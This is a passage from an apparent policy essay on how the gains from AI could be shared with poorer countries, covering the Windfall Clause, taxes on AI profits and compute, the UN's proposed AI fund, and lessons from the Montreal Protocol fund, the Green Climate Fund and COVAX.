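Workers can also move within a federation. If AI destroys office jobs in Ohio, the people who lose them can look for work in Texas without a visa. This mobility reduces the need for transfers, though it helps people with savings and skills more than others, and it can leave poor regions with fewer taxpayers. By contrast, someone in the Philippines who loses a call-centre job has no right to move to California, where the profits go.

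Finally, voters are more willing to pay for people they regard as their own. After unification, West Germans paid very large sums to the East. They probably wouldn't have done the same for an equally poor country elsewhere, even with a better transfer formula.

The EU meets only some of these conditions. It has effective courts and free movement of workers, but very little common taxation and a weaker shared identity than most nations. Its members share far less money and risk than American or German states do. Countries with none of the four conditions should probably expect to share even less. However, part of the gap between the EU and the United States comes from company ownership, which has little to do with political will.

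Even so, some of the tools need no common government. States can agree on a formula based on published statistics so that they don't have to bargain over every payment. They can choose to close only a small part of the gap, cap each member's bill, and set a date for reviewing the terms. They can also keep help for poor members separate from insurance premiums, as in the insurance pool described earlier.

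Because the pool would lack taxes and courts, members could pay some of the money in advance and let an arbitrator decide disputes. The pool could also make payments in stages, as the EU did with its recovery money. Poland waited until 2024 for its first regular payment because of a dispute with the Commission over the independence of Polish judges. Staged payments give the pool some power over members that receive money, but none over those that only pay in. To keep those members paying, the pool needs to offer something they want and would lose by leaving, such as access to a shared model or to other members' chips.

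## How could the gains from AI be transferred between countries?

Canada's federal government can top up poorer provinces' budgets because it collects taxes from the whole country. No institution can tax AI companies on behalf of the whole world, so money for poorer countries would have to come from company pledges, national taxes, shares in the companies or government budgets. The table's last column lists judgements about how easily someone could avoid paying.

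| Source | Who can collect it? | What triggers payment? | How could someone avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A trust or other body named in the contract | Profits above a set share of world output | Refuse to sign, split the company, or earn the profits in a firm that hasn't signed |
| Tax on AI profits | Mainly the developer's home country, and sometimes its customers' countries | Reported profits or sales | Report profits where taxes are low. A government can also keep the revenue |
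| Tax on compute | The country where the chips are | Buying or running chips | Build data centres elsewhere |
| Public shareholding | Whichever government or fund owns the shares | Dividends, or selling shares | Reinvest profits instead of paying dividends, or issue new shares that shrink the public stake |
| Government contribution | An international fund | A decision in each country's budget | Pledge little, pay late or cancel |

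### A promise made before the profits exist

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rate rises with a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

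In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty today, according to Dennis and colleagues. Split equally among that many people, the payment would be about $700 each.

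At today's world product of roughly $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe only $800 million. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion in profit. AI could therefore put many people out of work before the clause paid for much retraining.

The clause also raises far less if several companies share the profits. Five companies that each earned $1 trillion in 2060 would owe $7.32 billion each, or $36.6 billion together. That is less than 8% of what one company would owe on the same total. A company could exploit this by splitting itself up, unless the contract combined the profits of the parts.

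Companies might sign early because such large profits still look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the expected cost to a company in 2019 was about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance of the windfall and a 10% annual discount rate. (Their listed assumptions seem to give about $1 billion.) American courts usually let managers make donations that might benefit the company, and they judge the decision by what managers knew at the time.

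But a company that has promised to share its profits has more reason to escape the promise as those profits get closer. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares may turn out to be very valuable, but OpenAI changed the rule before paying anything out under it.

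O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. They argue for the clause because it needs the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority, and because it can send money abroad.

### Taxes and shares

The United States could tax most frontier AI profits and spend some of the revenue on foreign aid. Past aid spending gives little reason to expect this. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a further worry that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

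Customers' countries could themselves tax some of the profits. In October 2023, negotiators working through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a draft treaty covering companies in many industries with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. It would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit. The first $10 billion of profit falls within the 10% margin, so the countries where its customers are could tax a quarter of the other $30 billion, or $7.5 billion. A country with 2% of the company's sales could tax $150 million of this, which would raise $37.5 million at a tax rate of 25%.

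The treaty never came into force, because it couldn't without the United States. It would also have given the most tax revenue to countries that buy a lot, so taxing AI this way would have brought the poorest countries very little.

A tax on compute could start sooner because it doesn't depend on profits. If the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents ran all year, a tax of one cent per chip-hour would raise about $1.5 billion. Chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour, so few companies would move a data centre to avoid such a small tax. But the United States would collect most of the money and would have to agree to give it away.

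Governments could also jointly own shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Like the shares discussed earlier, these could partly make up for job losses from AI, but somebody would have to buy them first. If the fund spent 3% of its value each year, it would need $100 billion of shares to pay out $3 billion a year. A country with cheap electricity or good sites for data centres could perhaps ask for shares instead of cash, but most poor countries have neither.

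### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". UN members then asked the secretary-general, in *Objective 5.9*, for voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

The report suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly for countries with almost no AI capacity. Over two to four years, each country would get a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. If 50 countries split $3 billion over four years, each would get $15 million a year. That would buy about 500 AI chips with their servers and networking, with no money left to pay the people who run them.

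Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Technology platforms could add a donation of 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, but even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is only about $130 million a year. Passengers have to pay the charge in some countries, such as France, so a purely voluntary one might well raise less.

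Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI capacity. This suits a government with heavy debt payments, but does little for one that has already stopped paying, since it would have to find new money to spend on AI. Companies could donate computing time or training, and the UN would match these donations to countries that asked for them.

The fund apparently has no money yet. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (true only if that revenue is above $300 billion), according to UN News (2026). In July he said that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). At the time of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai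 Safety Framework* (2026), which mentions no pledges or payments.

The UN has made more progress with a network for sharing expertise, which now has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and that the summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

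### Three funds that have moved money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first, because switching to substitutes would cost them money and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did.

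The fund pays poorer countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of following the treaty. If a factory spends $3 million on equipment that uses a safer chemical, and the change saves it $500,000 in running costs, the fund pays $2.5 million. It doesn't pay to expand the factory. Rich countries contribute according to their shares of the UN budget, and they negotiate the total every three years. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and a disputed decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of both groups.

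The world has since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. The fund was only partly responsible, because affordable substitutes also became available and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Payment also didn't guarantee compliance. After 2012, emissions of one banned chemical rose, and scientists traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, even though the fund had paid China's industry to stop making it. Emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings and China took action.

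The Green Climate Fund helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Governments decide for themselves how much to pledge, and they don't always pay what they pledged. In the first round, they pledged $10.3 billion but signed contribution agreements for $8.3 billion. The difference was mostly due to the United States, which at first didn't pay $2 billion it had promised. It later paid half of that, made a new pledge of $3 billion, and in 2025 cancelled the $4 billion it hadn't yet paid.

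By the end of 2023, governments had pledged about $20 billion for the fund's first two rounds. The fund had approved about $13.5 billion for projects and paid out roughly $4 billion, a fifth of the pledges. Part of this gap is normal, since a dam that takes six years to build doesn't need all its money in the first year. But organisations must also pass a long approval process before they can apply, and this process is hardest for small local organisations.

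COVAX, launched in 2020, bought Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Richer participants paid for their own doses, and donors paid for those of 92 poorer economies. The plan was to distribute doses in proportion to population at first, until each participant had enough for 20% of its people. Joining gave rich countries a form of insurance, because nobody knew which vaccines would work and COVAX could order many kinds. But rich countries could also afford to order several kinds themselves. Many did so while belonging to COVAX, and their contracts came ahead of COVAX's.

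COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened in 2021. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries later donated spare doses, but many were close to expiring. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses.

| Fund | Who paid? | How much? | What happened? |
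|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Rich countries, by their UN budget shares | Roughly $5 billion agreed from 1991 to 2026 | Poorer countries joined the treaty and phased out nearly all the controlled chemicals |
| Green Climate Fund | Mostly rich countries, as much as they chose | By the end of 2023, about $20 billion pledged, $13.5 billion approved and $4 billion paid | Many projects, but slow payments and a large cancelled pledge |
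| COVAX | Richer participants for themselves, donors for 92 poorer economies | More than $10 billion from donors | Nearly two billion doses by the end of 2023, most of them too late for the worst of 2021 |

The Multilateral Fund had the easiest job of the three because it could count factories and price new equipment, and the task was cheap compared with changing the world's energy supply. It is a good model for helping poor countries follow AI safety rules, for example by paying to test a hospital chatbot in local languages. It is a worse model for sharing AI profits, because nobody can calculate an agreed extra cost of being poor for a fund to cover.

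COVAX most closely resembles the regional chip pools proposed in Barbados. If rich countries and large companies have already reserved most of next year's chips, a pool that orders later will have to wait. To avoid this, a pool would need to sign its own contracts early, with manufacturers in more than one country if possible, and have enough cash to pay deposits.

### What to pay, and when

Cash lets a country buy whatever it needs most, which may have nothing to do with AI. For workers who lose their jobs, cash is clearly better than a chatbot subscription. However, a government may keep the money from the people it is meant for. Paying people directly avoids this, but Dennis and colleagues note that outsiders would then make decisions usually left to the country itself, which is a bigger objection when the sums are large.

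Services make more sense when a country can't buy what it needs on the market, or when it's much cheaper for countries to buy together. But access alone often isn't enough. In November, the UN's scientific panel found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around its safeguards more easily in some of them, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A country with free access to a model would still need native speakers to test it and engineers to adapt it.

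The fund's income could be set by a formula or depend on what donors offer each year. With a formula, like those used for equalisation, poor countries don't have to ask for money again after every election in a donor country. The Multilateral Fund combines the two approaches by fixing each country's share and leaving only the total to be negotiated. This seems to have worked well because there was less to argue about, although Russia and other former Soviet countries fell years behind on their payments.

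Timing matters at least as much. A pledge of future profits costs little to make but provides nothing now, when poor countries need electricity, internet connections and engineers. Governments can provide money sooner by borrowing against their promises. For example, donors signed legally binding promises to fund childhood vaccines over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, acting as treasurer, sold bonds backed by those promises, which made the money available at once and nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the bonds' first five years. Governments could raise the UN's $3 billion the same way, but investors would be much less willing to lend against a Windfall Clause that may never pay. The clause is better suited to adding money later if AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich.

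### Fairness or mutual advantage?

One argument for transfers is that poorer countries are owed a share. Developers train their models on writing and pictures from people all over the world, most of whom were never paid. *Democratising AI* treats profit sharing partly as compensation for this work. O'Keefe and colleagues add that everyone should share in the reward from advanced AI because they all bear the risk of its development. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

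These arguments support different payments. Compensation for training data would favour countries, including many rich ones, whose people have written a lot online. Compensation for risk might mean an equal amount for every person on Earth. Payments based on need would go mostly to the poorest, whatever they contributed.

The argument from mutual advantage is that givers benefit too, as they do from the side payments and strategic offers described earlier. The UN report calls AI capacity-building an investment instead of charity, because new users become new markets. Guterres likewise says that his fund would benefit the companies building AI. But a company gains these customers whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let its competitors pay. The Multilateral Fund offered its donors a more definite benefit, since rich countries couldn't protect the ozone layer while China and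 India were building factories that used CFCs.

Mutual advantage is probably a more reliable motive than fairness. Rich countries have paid most of what they promised to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, while most of them still miss their aid target. But a fund based only on mutual advantage would leave out countries that have nothing the leading AI countries want. Chad, for example, has few customers to offer and little influence over AI safety. Only the fairness argument covers such countries, and it will probably raise little money.

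### Do conditions buy obedience?

Poor countries have good reason to distrust money that comes with conditions. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread by itself. The state could then offer to ease the restriction for countries that sign an agreement in its favour, which would give back only part of what it had taken away.

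A useful test is therefore whether a country that refuses an offer ends up worse off than if nobody had made it. If the United States offers Ghana free computing time in return for Ghana protecting it from theft, Ghana can say no and lose nothing. But the same offer becomes a threat if the United States first blocks chip sales to Ghana, because Ghana can then no longer refuse and still buy the chips.

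The Montreal Protocol doesn't entirely pass this test, because its trade restrictions made staying out more costly. It was still fair in other ways. Rich countries accepted the same limits and had to meet them about ten years earlier, the limits dealt directly with the harm, and poorer countries had half the seats on the committee that spent the money. An AI fund could reasonably require recipients to secure dangerous models if its donors did the same. But it would be buying obedience if it required them to leave WAICO or vote with a donor at the UN.

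Even a fair offer of an AI service can turn into pressure once hospitals and tax offices depend on it. A fund could reduce this danger by committing money for several years and letting a committee with equal representation, instead of a single donor, decide whether a country has broken the rules. It could also give every poor country a basic amount with no conditions beyond honest accounting, and pay extra to those that accept safety rules. A government that objected to the safety rules could then turn down the extra money and still receive the basic amount.

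Conditions can also become harder to accept over time. Dennis and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons while a few kept theirs. The treaty made its members safer, but they have increasingly resented the inequality. If an AI fund asks poor countries to give up frontier development, those countries should insist on a date for renegotiating the terms.
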